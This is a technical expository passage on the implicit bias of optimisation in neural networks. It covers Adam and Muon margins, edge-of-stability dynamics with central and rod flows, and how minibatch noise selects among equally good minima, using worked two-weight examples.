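Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ratio of the diagonal weights is 2 in the Frobenius solution and 1 in the spectral solution. With ε = 0 and the standard five applications of the polynomial, the ratio is about 0.62, so training maximises neither margin. With a positive ε, runs of 500,000 steps approached a ratio of 2, and did so sooner when ε was larger. As with Adam, the final limit may be a poor guide to the result of a run of ordinary length.

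### From linear models to deep networks

In a linear classifier, a norm on the weights is also a norm on the function, but this no longer holds in a deeper network. We can add the outputs of two copies of the two-weight network, one for each input, to get a₁b₁z₁ + a₂b₂z₂. This is a linear function with effective weights w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, so the combined network can represent exactly the same classifiers as the linear model.

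When gradient flow trains this model on (3, 1), starting with a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, all positive, the first effective weight grows as the cube of the second. If both effective weights start at 0.1, w₁ has reached 100 by the time w₂ reaches 1. The direction converges to (1, 0) instead of (3, 1), although the loss and training method are the same. For given products w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, the smallest possible sum of squares of the four weights is 2(|w₁| + |w₂|), so a Euclidean margin in those weights becomes an ℓ₁ margin in the function. Predicting which classifier training will produce therefore requires knowing the architecture as well as the norm.

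The theorems for deep networks are also weaker. They concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) showed that under steepest descent with infinitesimal steps, a margin in the corresponding norm starts to increase once the network classifies all its training data correctly, and that any limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the margin problem. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the KKT result to Adam with ε = 0 and to Muon with exact orthogonalisation. They assumed a smooth network, continuous training with a decaying learning rate, and a direction that converges with a positive margin.

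A KKT point need not have the largest margin. If a₁ and b₁ start at exactly zero in the example above, they stay there and the direction converges to (0, 1), a KKT point whose margin is a third of the largest possible. Such a start has probability zero, but larger networks can reach suboptimal solutions from ordinary starting points. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on two-layer ReLU networks trained to classify artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam produced a curved boundary closer to the best possible classifier and achieved higher test accuracy.

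That result supports the view in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) that an optimiser affects the kind of solution as well as the speed of training. But a more effective optimiser doesn't always find a more useful solution. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which uses curvature to choose its steps. With extensive training, the quasi-Newton method found deeper minima that stochastic gradient descent did not reach, but these generalised less well to test data.

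### Language models at nearly equal loss

The maximum-margin theorems do not apply directly to the pretraining of language models. The same words can be followed by different words in different documents, so no model can predict every next word with certainty, and the data are not separable in the sense the theorems require. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the optimiser changes what these models learn, and they must distinguish between an optimiser that reaches a different solution and one that only reaches a lower loss.

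*Nexus* (2026) comes close to doing so with models of 3 billion parameters. Muon reached a pretraining loss of 1.577 and an average accuracy of 39.4% on eight downstream benchmarks, compared with 1.606 and 37.1% for AdamW. Nexus, the paper's proposed training method, had nearly the same pretraining loss as AdamW but performed comparably to Muon on the benchmarks. The paper therefore attributes Muon's advantage mainly to its lower loss and Nexus's to implicit bias. This is evidence that models with equal loss can differ in useful ways, but it doesn't show that Muon's spectral norm produces such a difference.

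In smaller models, even a gap in the loss may have no visible effect on task accuracy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million parameters, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. Both were built on Mamba, an alternative to the attention-based design of most language models. Their validation losses differed by 0.017. The Muon model did better on four of seven tasks and the AdamW model on three, and their mean accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. Models of this size perform close to chance on several of the tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

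Differences that benchmarks miss might appear when a model trains further on a new task. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining caused less forgetting. Using Muon throughout gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than AdamW on general instructions, but Muon did less well on mathematics and code, despite starting from a better pretrained model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) also finds different trade-offs for the two optimisers, and that which one does better in fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.

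*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found little penalty for switching. Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning could reduce forgetting but did not improve final performance in general fine-tuning. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, using Muon for a larger share of the fine-tuning steps generally helped, regardless of which optimiser was used for pretraining. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, AdamW and Muon changed the weights in geometrically different ways but performed comparably. In these runs, forgetting correlated more closely with how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their starting values than with the choice of optimiser.

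## Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability

Gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss at every step only if the learning rate η is below 2/M, where M bounds the curvature in the region that training visits. In deep networks, this condition usually fails partway through training, even with noise-free gradients computed on the full dataset. The sharpness (the maximum curvature at the current weights) rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays close to it. From then on, the loss rises on some steps but keeps falling over the long run.

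### The threshold

The loss L = Sx²/2 has curvature S everywhere, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is below 1/η, x shrinks without changing sign. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, x jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer to it. If S is above 2/η, x lands further away each time.

With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At S = 190, the distance from the minimum shrinks by a tenth per step. At S = 210, it grows by a tenth per step, so after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

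On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point if even one eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η. A neural network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and only over short distances, so training can behave differently.

### A run that reaches the threshold

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a Vision Transformer, an image network built on attention, on a subset of CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose from the start, which is called progressive sharpening, and reached 200 near step 2,900.

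The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose as the swings grew. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the sharpness started to climb again. This cycle repeated for the rest of training. Near step 3,600, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200, and the weights oscillated along two directions at once, then later along three.

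Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. Researchers have since observed it in experiments on datasets as large as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. In this regime the loss is no longer a Lyapunov function for gradient descent, because it often rises from one step to the next.

### Why the swings stop growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee traced the drop in sharpness to the third derivatives of the loss in 2023 and named the effect self-stabilisation. Let w̄ be the centre of the swing, u a unit vector in the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced weights is then

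∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …

where S and its gradient ∇S belong to the centre w̄. The term xSu throws the weights back across the valley and so produces the oscillation. It changes sign at every step and largely cancels over time. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its effect accumulates. Each step therefore includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness itself, of size ηx²/2. Small swings barely affect the sharpness, but large ones quickly bring it down.

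Two variables are enough to see this happen. Take

L(x, y) = yx²/2 + (y − 4.5)²/2

The curvature along x is y, and the loss has a local minimum at (0, 4.5), where the sharpness is 4.5. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle there. Starting from (0.1, 4), x changes sign at every step and grows, while y climbs to about 4.48. As the swings in x widen, the x² term pushes y back down, past 4 to about 3.87. The swings then shrink, and the weights settle into a cycle between (1, 4) and (−1, 4).

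The loss is 2.125 at both points of the cycle and zero at the local minimum. The centre of the cycle, (0, 4), is not a critical point, because increasing y would lower the loss. Predicting that training settles into this cycle requires knowing the learning rate as well as the loss surface.

### The central flow

Deep networks rarely settle into such a regular cycle. When the loss is sharp in several directions, the oscillations interact and are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore model only the path around which the network oscillates, which they call the central flow.

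When only one direction is sharp, averaging the expanded gradient over the swings removes the term in x and replaces x² by its average, σ². The centre then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + (σ²/2)∇S(w)]

To find σ², they take it as an observed fact that the sharpness stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = η⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ − (ησ²/2)‖∇S‖²

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Setting this rate to zero gives

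σ² = 2⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩/‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness. If it is negative, the sharpness falls without oscillation, so σ² is zero and the centre follows gradient flow again. In the two-variable example, −∇L at (0, 4) is (0, 0.5) and ∇S is (0, 1). The formula gives σ² = 1, which matches the swing between x = 1 and x = −1.

Substituting σ² into the flow gives

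dw/dt = −η[∇L − (⟨∇L, ∇S⟩/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

This is gradient flow without the component that would raise the sharpness. The centre descends the loss within the region where S ≤ 2/η, and moves along the boundary if it gets there. It can stop at an ordinary critical point, or at a boundary point where the loss could fall further only if the sharpness rose. The point (0, 4) is of the second kind, and is a KKT point for minimising the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η.

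The loss at the centre never rises along this flow, so it is a Lyapunov function for the smoothed path, though not for the individual steps. At the boundary the centre does not move along the loss gradient, so the loss is not a potential in the strict sense, although Cohen and colleagues call it a potential function.

The learning rate η therefore sets both the speed of training and the limit on sharpness. Halving η doubles the limit, which can change where training ends up as well as how long it takes.

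The loss at the actual weights is higher on average than the loss at the centre of the valley, because the weights bounce between its walls. The difference is σ²/η, which is half the curvature (2/η) times the mean squared displacement (σ²). In the two-variable example, the difference is 2 and the loss at the centre is 0.125, which add up to the observed 2.125. Part of the training loss at a high learning rate therefore comes from bouncing, and lowering the learning rate late in training can remove that part.

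When there are several sharp directions, a matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ must be a valid covariance matrix, keep every eigenvalue of the Hessian at or below 2/η, and be nonzero only along directions whose eigenvalues have reached that limit. These three conditions determine Σ uniquely.

### How well it predicts real runs

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow side by side from the same starting weights. They tested six architectures, three on a subset of CIFAR-10 and three on sorting short sequences, with both squared error and cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to many classes). The distance between the two paths generally stayed small, and much smaller than the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow. The central flow also gave accurate values for the smoothed loss and for the size of the swings along each sharp direction. The network's outputs under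 the central flow generally matched those under gradient descent, while gradient flow produced different ones.

The match was worse at larger learning rates, after large spikes in the gradient, and for networks with ReLU units or other non-smooth components. It was often worse for cross-entropy than for squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. At very high learning rates, some real runs diverged midway, which never happened under the central flow.

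These results are strong for a non-rigorous derivation, since the flow has to match an entire path through weight space and not just a final loss. But simulating the flow requires repeatedly estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and how they change, so all the tests used small networks and datasets. The derivation also assumes the limit of 2/η, so the flow's accuracy doesn't explain why training reaches that limit.

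### The edge coupling

The critical points of the loss are the points where gradient descent stands still, but they say nothing about cycles. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, defines a function of two settings of the weights that covers both:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Litman calls A the edge coupling. Its gradient with respect to w is ∇L(w) − (w − w′)/η, which is zero exactly when w′ = w − η∇L(w), meaning that one step of gradient descent leads from w to w′. By symmetry, the gradient with respect to w′ is zero exactly when one step leads from w′ back to w. Both conditions hold at a critical point of A, so w and w′ are either the same fixed point or the two points of a two-step cycle.

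Litman also uses the coupling to work out how cycles first appear. Small cycles can branch off from a minimum when 2/η passes an eigenvalue of the Hessian. In two-layer linear networks, their width grows as the square root of the amount by which η exceeds its critical value. For the two-weight model at η = 1.1, Litman's formula gives a swing of 0.15 to either side, which agrees with the cycle between 0.81 and 1.12.

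Gradient descent does not minimise the coupling, which can rise or fall during a run and so is not a Lyapunov function in either direction. For L = √(1 + x²) with η = 4, the minimum at zero has curvature 1, above the threshold of ½. A run that starts close to zero therefore moves away and settles into a cycle between √3 and −√3, while the coupling of successive weights rises from about 2 to 2.5. With η = 0.5, the coupling falls as the weights approach the minimum.

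Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, clarify what kind of critical point a stable cycle is. They replace w and w′ by their midpoint w̄ and half their difference, δ, and halve the coupling:

Ψ(w̄, δ) = ½[L(w̄ + δ) + L(w̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

If the Hessian is the same at both ends of a cycle, the cycle is linearly stable exactly when Ψ curves upward in every direction of the midpoint w̄ and downward in every direction of the swing δ. Such a cycle is a min-max point of Ψ. For √(1 + x²), the curvature is 1/8 in w̄ and −3/8 in δ.

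The argument does not cover cycles whose ends have different Hessians, such as the one between (1, 4) and (−1, 4). That cycle is stable, but Ψ is flat along the direction of the swing, so Ψ does not have a strict maximum there.

### Does the coupling force sharpness to the threshold?

Litman argues that earlier accounts explain why sharpness stays near 2/η but not why training gets there from an arbitrary start, and offers a theorem to fill the gap. Let d be a step and r the average curvature along it, with more weight on the part near its start. The loss then changes by exactly

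L(w + d) − L(w) = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

so it falls when r is below 2/η and rises when r is above. Adding this up over a run that starts at w₀ gives a lower bound on the largest value of r:

max r ≥ 2/η − 2(L(w₀) − L_inf)/E

Here L_inf is the lowest value the loss can approach, and E is the sum of all the squared step lengths. If E grows without limit, the bound rises toward 2/η, so the curvature during the run must come arbitrarily close to that threshold or exceed it.

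The strength of the bound depends on how large E becomes. On L = Sx²/2 with S below 2/η, the steps shrink so quickly that E approaches ηSx₀²/(2 − ηS), where x₀ is the starting point. The bound then approaches S, the constant curvature of L, so the theorem does not imply any increase in curvature.

The bound is also uninformative early in an ordinary run. While the curvature along the steps is far below 2/η, each step lowers the loss by about ‖d‖²/η, so E is about η times the fall in loss so far and the bound is roughly zero or negative. E can become much larger only if the weights keep moving without a matching fall in the loss, as they do once they oscillate. The theorem therefore explains why the curvature along the steps must average 2/η during sustained oscillation with a bounded loss, but not why the oscillation begins.

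The curvature r is also a property of the path between two settings of the weights, and it can differ considerably from the sharpness at either end. In the cycle for √(1 + x²), the curvature is 1/8 at both ends and 1 halfway between them, while r equals the threshold, ½.

In Litman's experiments, r was close to the sharpness. When a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, both levelled off near 2/η = 4. At each of four learning rates, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, approached 2/η over 4,000 steps. Litman acknowledges that the theorem does not predict how long the curvature stays near the threshold or how the loss falls during that time.

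### Rod flow and edge flow

The central flow takes the limit on sharpness as an assumption. Rod flow, a model by Regis and Chewi, does without it by giving the swing its own equation. They picture two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod, whose midpoint descends on Ψ while its half-length δ ascends:

dw̄/dt = −ηg,  dδ/dt = ηh − 2δ

Here g is the average of the gradients at the two ends and h is half their difference. For a short rod along a direction of curvature S, h is about Sδ, so δ grows at the rate ηS − 2. The swing grows when S is above the threshold 2/η and shrinks when S is below it, as in gradient descent.

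With one sharp direction, let s be the size of the swing and e = ηS − 2 the excess sharpness. Write a for ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ and c for ‖∇S‖². To leading order,

ds/dt = es,  de/dt = η²(a − cs²/2)

These equations resemble the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. Excess sharpness makes the swings grow, and large swings reduce the sharpness. If a and c are constant and positive, s and e follow a closed loop. In the first equation, e is the rate of change of log s, and log s returns to its starting value after each loop, so e must average zero. The average sharpness is therefore 2/η, which is an assumption in the central flow but follows from the dynamics here. Because e also returns to its starting value, s² must average 2a/c, which is the σ² of the central flow.

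Berthier (2026) had already separated three time scales in this process. The displacement changes sign at every step, the size of the swing rises and falls over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages out only the sign changes, whereas the central flow also averages out the rise and fall of the swing. The central flow's sharpness therefore stays at exactly 2/η, while rod flow's sharpness fluctuates around that value.

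Edge flow (Marion, 2026) is another smooth model whose sharpness fluctuates around the threshold. Regis and Chewi compared all three models, and a fourth of the same kind, with gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a small fully connected network and a convolutional network, rod flow stayed three to four times closer to the true centre than the next-best model. On a Vision Transformer, the models' distances from the centre were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly closer than the others. Every model was more than ten times closer than gradient flow.

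Training can oscillate along several sharp directions, although a rod has only one direction. Regis and Chewi found that the rod turns back and forth among the sharp directions. In a run with two of them, the average of the rod's swings over about 250 steps nearly matched the central flow's covariance matrix. The flows tracked training less accurately with each new sharp direction. Their error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did.

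When self-stabilisation begins depends partly on the computer's rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, swings along the sharpest direction would decay almost to nothing before the threshold and then take a long time to grow back. In practice, rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ stop the swings from becoming that small, so gradient descent self-stabilises sooner than the exact equations imply. Rod flow reproduces this timing only when Regis and Chewi impose a small minimum on the swing's size. Edge flow includes a similar device.

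### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Momentum raises the threshold because it averages successive gradients, and gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel. Suppose the running average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step and adds 1 − β times the new gradient. An alternating gradient produces an alternating average that is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times as large. With the common choice β = 0.9, this factor is 1/19, so the sharpness can reach 38/η before the swings grow.

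RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, and its stability depends on the sharpness after this rescaling. Oscillation reduces the rescaled sharpness both by lowering the curvature itself, as in gradient descent, and by enlarging the gradients, which increases the divisor and shortens the steps. The rescaled sharpness rises when the gradients shrink, so RMSProp can reach the edge of stability even on a quadratic loss, whose curvature is constant.

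Cohen and colleagues first analysed a simplified version with one step size for all weights. At the edge, its step size is on average 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever the learning rate. The learning rate only controls how strongly the oscillations push the sharpness down. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the central flow but kept the step size at 2/S, training was slower in the long run because it moved into sharper regions, where only small steps are stable. A high learning rate speeds up this method indirectly, by leading it to flatter regions.

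RMSProp itself behaves similarly, but with a separate step size for each weight. These step sizes eventually come close to solving an optimisation problem that involves the Hessian, although the algorithm never computes it. A hidden objective is harder to identify here than for gradient descent. The central flow of the simplified method is not a gradient flow, and Cohen and colleagues note that its form does not immediately suggest any scalar that always decreases.

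With β = 0.9, Adam's rescaled sharpness should hover at 38/η, the threshold for momentum. Regis and Chewi derived a rod flow and a central flow for Adam and tested them on the same three architectures with standard settings. In the real runs, the rescaled sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/η, and both flows followed the weights more closely than a flow without oscillations. The results for AdamW on a fully connected network were similar.

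The comparison of Adam with sign descent on separable data relied on gradients that change slowly. At the edge of stability, part of the gradient reverses at every step, and these oscillations help set Adam's step sizes. Showing that the bias towards the ℓ∞ margin also holds in this regime would therefore need a further argument.

### Why sharpness rises

In all these models, the oscillations persist because descent on the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up. If that push stopped, σ² would fall to zero and training would leave the edge. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained, and they assume it in their analysis. Rod flow starts from the same loss, so it includes whatever sharpening that loss produces. Litman's theorem is informative only after the oscillation has started.

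Sharpness increases even in some simple models. Under gradient flow from (0.5, 0), the sharpness of the two-weight network rises from 1.13 to 2.02 as the weights grow. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2023) found progressive sharpening in regression models whose outputs are quadratic in the weights. But a loss that is quadratic in the weights has constant sharpness, so progressive sharpening must depend on how a network turns weights into outputs. The central flow cannot explain this dependence because its equations use only the loss as a function of the weights, not the structure of the network.

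For the same reason, the central flow can't be used to work out how the limit on sharpness affects the trained network. A higher learning rate leads to weights where the loss is flatter, but how that changes the network's answers on new inputs depends on the architecture and the data. Even the stable phase is not fully understood. Gradient descent follows gradient flow closely until it reaches the edge, but the known bounds on the gap between them grow exponentially with time.

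Random minibatches are known to reduce curvature even more strongly than full-batch oscillations do, but it is unclear whether the weights still oscillate around any smooth, predictable path when they are used.

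## Minibatch noise: how random batches choose among equal solutions

Full-batch gradient descent is too slow for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random batch of B examples and steps against the gradient of their average loss, ℓ_B:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇ℓ_B(θₖ)

If the batches are independent, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. The average step is then an ordinary gradient step on the loss L, and L is still a potential for the update field. But the size of the noise around that average varies with the values of the weights. Over thousands of steps, this variation moves the weights along the flat directions of the loss, so SGD can settle in a different place from gradient descent.

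### Noisy labels in the two-weight network

Take the network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, and keep the input at 1. Suppose the labels now scatter around 1, so that each label is 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². The average loss is (1 − xy)²/2 + σ²/2, so every point with xy = 1 is still a minimum. If the noise in a batch averages ε̄, the batch gradient is

(ye, xe), where e = xy − 1 − ε̄

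On the curve this gradient averages zero, but its mean squared length is (σ²/B)(x² + y²). The noise is therefore strongest where the weights are most unequal. With exact labels, the gradient would have no noise on the curve, because a network that fits every example has a zero gradient on every batch.

As in full-batch training, one step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η²e², but e is now the error on the batch, which does not settle to zero. On the curve, e² averages about σ²/B, so the imbalance shrinks toward zero by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step. The gradient for x is proportional to y and the gradient for y to x, so the noise in each step moves the smaller weight further. Descent then returns the weights to the curve and barely changes the imbalance.

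With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and one example per batch, a run starting at (2, 0) comes close to the curve within about a hundred steps, near (2.06, 0.49). From there the imbalance halves roughly every 6,900 steps, and the weights eventually fluctuate around (1, 1), the flattest point on the positive branch. Batches of ten make the drift ten times slower, and halving the learning rate makes it four times slower. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in four simulated runs with random inputs. Each fell quickly onto the curve and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the start.

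### The modified loss

Larger networks rarely allow such an exact calculation. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, instead study a modified loss, which they call the entropic loss:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B(θ)‖²

E is the average over random batches. To see where the extra term comes from, fix one batch and write g and H for the gradient and Hessian of its loss. Gradient flow for a time η takes the weights to

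θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + …

because the gradient changes along the way. A single finite step takes them to θ − ηg. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the batch's loss adds (η/2)Hg to its gradient, and over a time η this cancels the unwanted term. Gradient flow on the corrected loss then matches the finite step up to an error of order η³. Averaging the corrected losses over all batches gives F.

The mean squared batch gradient has two parts:

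E‖∇ℓ_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + V/B

V is the variance of the gradients of single examples, summed over all weights. The first part is present even without noise and is zero at every minimum of L. The second part can differ between minima with the same loss. In the two-weight network, V is σ²(x² + y²), so the added term on the curve is (ησ²/4B)(x² + y²), which is smallest at the balanced points. Gradient flow on F also reduces the imbalance at the rate found above.

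The averaging is the weakest step in this derivation. V does not affect the average SGD step, but it does affect gradient flow on F. In the two-weight network, the drift comes from the spread of the steps around their mean, and F gives the correct rate. The one-step argument does not guarantee this for other networks, so F has to be tested in experiments.

### Balance between layers

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units also applies to whole layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing another's by α divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second's by α. The loss is constant along this direction, but the noise term is not. Ziyin and colleagues use this to prove a layer-balance theorem. At any local minimum of F, every pair of layers i and j satisfies

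η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, gᵢ is the batch gradient for those weights, and γ is the strength of a penalty γ‖θ‖² on large weights. Without the penalty, all layers have the same mean squared gradient. With the penalty and a vanishing learning rate, all weight matrices have the same squared norm. In the two-weight network, both conditions hold at the same points because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. In most networks the conditions conflict, and training settles between them.

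Ziyin and colleagues tested the theorem on a two-layer ReLU network, using MNIST images as inputs and the outputs of another ReLU network as targets. As the noise term fell during training, the gradients of the two layers became more equal, but this balance did not track the loss. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes. The gradients then grew, as one would expect if the high learning rate had been penalising them, although other causes are possible in a network that normalises its layers. A second cut after 150 passes had little effect, which they attributed to the learning rate already being very low.

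The theorem means that the conservation laws of gradient flow do not hold in noisy training. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a continuous symmetry of the loss can remain a symmetry of F across a range of learning rates and penalties only if it preserves the norm of the weights, as a rotation does. Rescaling two layers against each other changes the norm, so the starting imbalance between them should stop mattering given enough time.

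The noise can also make the hidden layers of separately trained networks more alike. Ziyin and colleagues consider two deep linear networks trained without a weight penalty on different invertible transformations of the same data. In the limit of a small learning rate, if both reach a global minimum of F, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. Almost none of the global minima of L have this property.

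### Does noise lead to flat minima?

In 2016 Keskar and colleagues reported that small batches lead to flatter minima than large ones, and that these minima generalise better. Many later papers explain SGD's success this way. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) starts from the observation that SGD's noise tends to be strongest in directions where the loss is most curved. In a model with one flat and one sharp direction, such noise adds to the loss a term that depends on flatness. However, the form of the noise is an assumption of the model and is not derived from data.

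Flatness alone can't explain good generalisation. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the sharpness arbitrarily without changing the function. Noise could still lead the weights to settle in flat minima, but Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that this happens only under a condition on the labels.

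They measure flatness by the total curvature, the sum of all the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Suppose a network with several outputs fits the true relationship by squared error, and the labels for output j carry independent noise of variance σⱼ². If fⱼ is the j-th output, then at the minimum

total curvature = Σⱼ E‖∇fⱼ‖²

V = Σⱼ σⱼ² E‖∇fⱼ‖²

If all outputs are equally noisy, V is proportional to the total curvature. But if one output has almost no noise, it can be very sensitive to the weights while adding almost nothing to V, so the total curvature can rise as V falls.

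A two-layer linear network that learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs to two outputs is enough to show this. Let the first layer multiply the inputs by a₁ and a₂, and let the second layer multiply the results by 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. The other weights are zero at this point, but training can still change them. The network copies its inputs for any nonzero a₁ and a₂. If the inputs have variance 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the noise variances, scaled so that they average 1, then up to constant factors

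total curvature = Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 1/aᵢ²)

V = Σᵢ (aᵢ² + λᵢ/aᵢ²)

The total curvature is lowest at aᵢ = 1 and V is lowest at aᵢ = λᵢ^(1/4), so the two minima coincide only if the noise is the same on every output. If the noise on one output has 100 times the standard deviation of that on the other, V is lowest at a₁ = 1.19 and a₂ = 0.12, where the total curvature is 18 times its minimum.

Xu and colleagues solved this problem for linear networks of any depth, in the limit of a small learning rate. The loss has arbitrarily sharp global minima, but all the global minima of F have the same total curvature. This curvature is the lowest possible if the noise is even across outputs, and it grows without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. On the same data, a run can therefore sharpen if it starts in a flat region and flatten if it starts in a sharp one, so we can learn little about the effect of the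 noise from whether curvature rises or falls in one run.

In experiments with three-layer linear networks, one output had noise with a standard deviation of 10 and the other 0.1. For this uneven noise, the formula gives a final total curvature of about 258, compared with 12 for the flattest solution. The curvature rose during training with SGD and stopped rising after a switch to full-batch gradient descent. When both outputs had noise with a standard deviation of 10, training reached the flattest solution. The effect of the switch distinguishes this rise from the progressive sharpening that precedes the edge of stability, which occurs without any noise.

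They also trained a small transformer, with one two-headed attention layer, to imitate a wider one on random sequences. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 on one output and 0.04 on the rest led to higher total curvature and a higher largest eigenvalue than noise of 4 on every output. The runs with equal noise on every output had more noise overall, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of uneven noise from the effect of the amount of noise.

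Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may sharpen for the same reason, since a word like "the" is much easier to predict than a noun. However, language models usually train with cross-entropy, which changes the argument. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next word, the Hessian equals the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses this identity to estimate curvature. The identity makes the total curvature at such a minimum equal to V, however uneven the noise is, so F does favour flat solutions there. Xu and colleagues did find sharper solutions with cross-entropy on MNIST, but each of their noisy labels was a list of probabilities instead of a single class, which the identity does not cover.

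### Many ways to compute the identity

The copying task also shows what noise does to the division of labour between layers. Arditi and colleagues studied a network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

Here x is a list of inputs, I is the identity matrix, and the labels are the inputs plus noise. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task exactly, and so does any invertible first layer I + W₁ followed by its inverse.

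With 16 inputs and even noise, SGD made each layer a nearly orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, and the second layer undid the first. With uneven noise, the singular values of the first layer closely followed the fourth roots λᵢ^(1/4). Adding weight decay brought the network close to the zero-weight solution when the noise was even. When the noise was uneven, weight decay moved the singular values towards 1, but not all of them reached it, as F predicts for any finite amount of decay. In a three-layer network, only the first and last layers showed the effect of uneven noise.

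Arditi and colleagues changed the outcome by replacing each weight matrix W with a product AB of two trainable matrices, which leaves the set of functions the network can compute unchanged. The gradient for A has B as a factor and vice versa, so both gradients are zero at A = B = 0 for every batch, whatever its labels. Without weight decay, the products collapsed to zero from starting points where the directly trained matrices stayed away from zero. The collapse also occurred with a ReLU between the factors. Knowing the loss as a function of the network's output is therefore not enough to predict the weights, even when the noise in the data is fully known.

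### Curvature that confines noisy training

Noise may also explain why training doesn't wander along the low-loss paths that connect separately trained networks. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls vary in steepness:

L(x, y) = g(y)x²/2

The valley floor lies along x = 0, and g(y) is the curvature across it. Suppose the noise has the same strength T everywhere, so that x² averages T/g(y). The average force along the valley is then −(T/2)g′(y)/g(y), the same as the force from gradient descent on (T/2) log g(y). (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of ½.) The weights drift towards the wider parts of the valley, even though its floor is level. In the long run, they spend half as much time in one stretch of the valley as in an equally long stretch with a quarter of the curvature.

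To look for this force in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and joined pairs of them by low-loss paths. The loss was often lower along a path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed a network partway along a path and ran SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network returned to the nearer end, even when this raised the loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the return.

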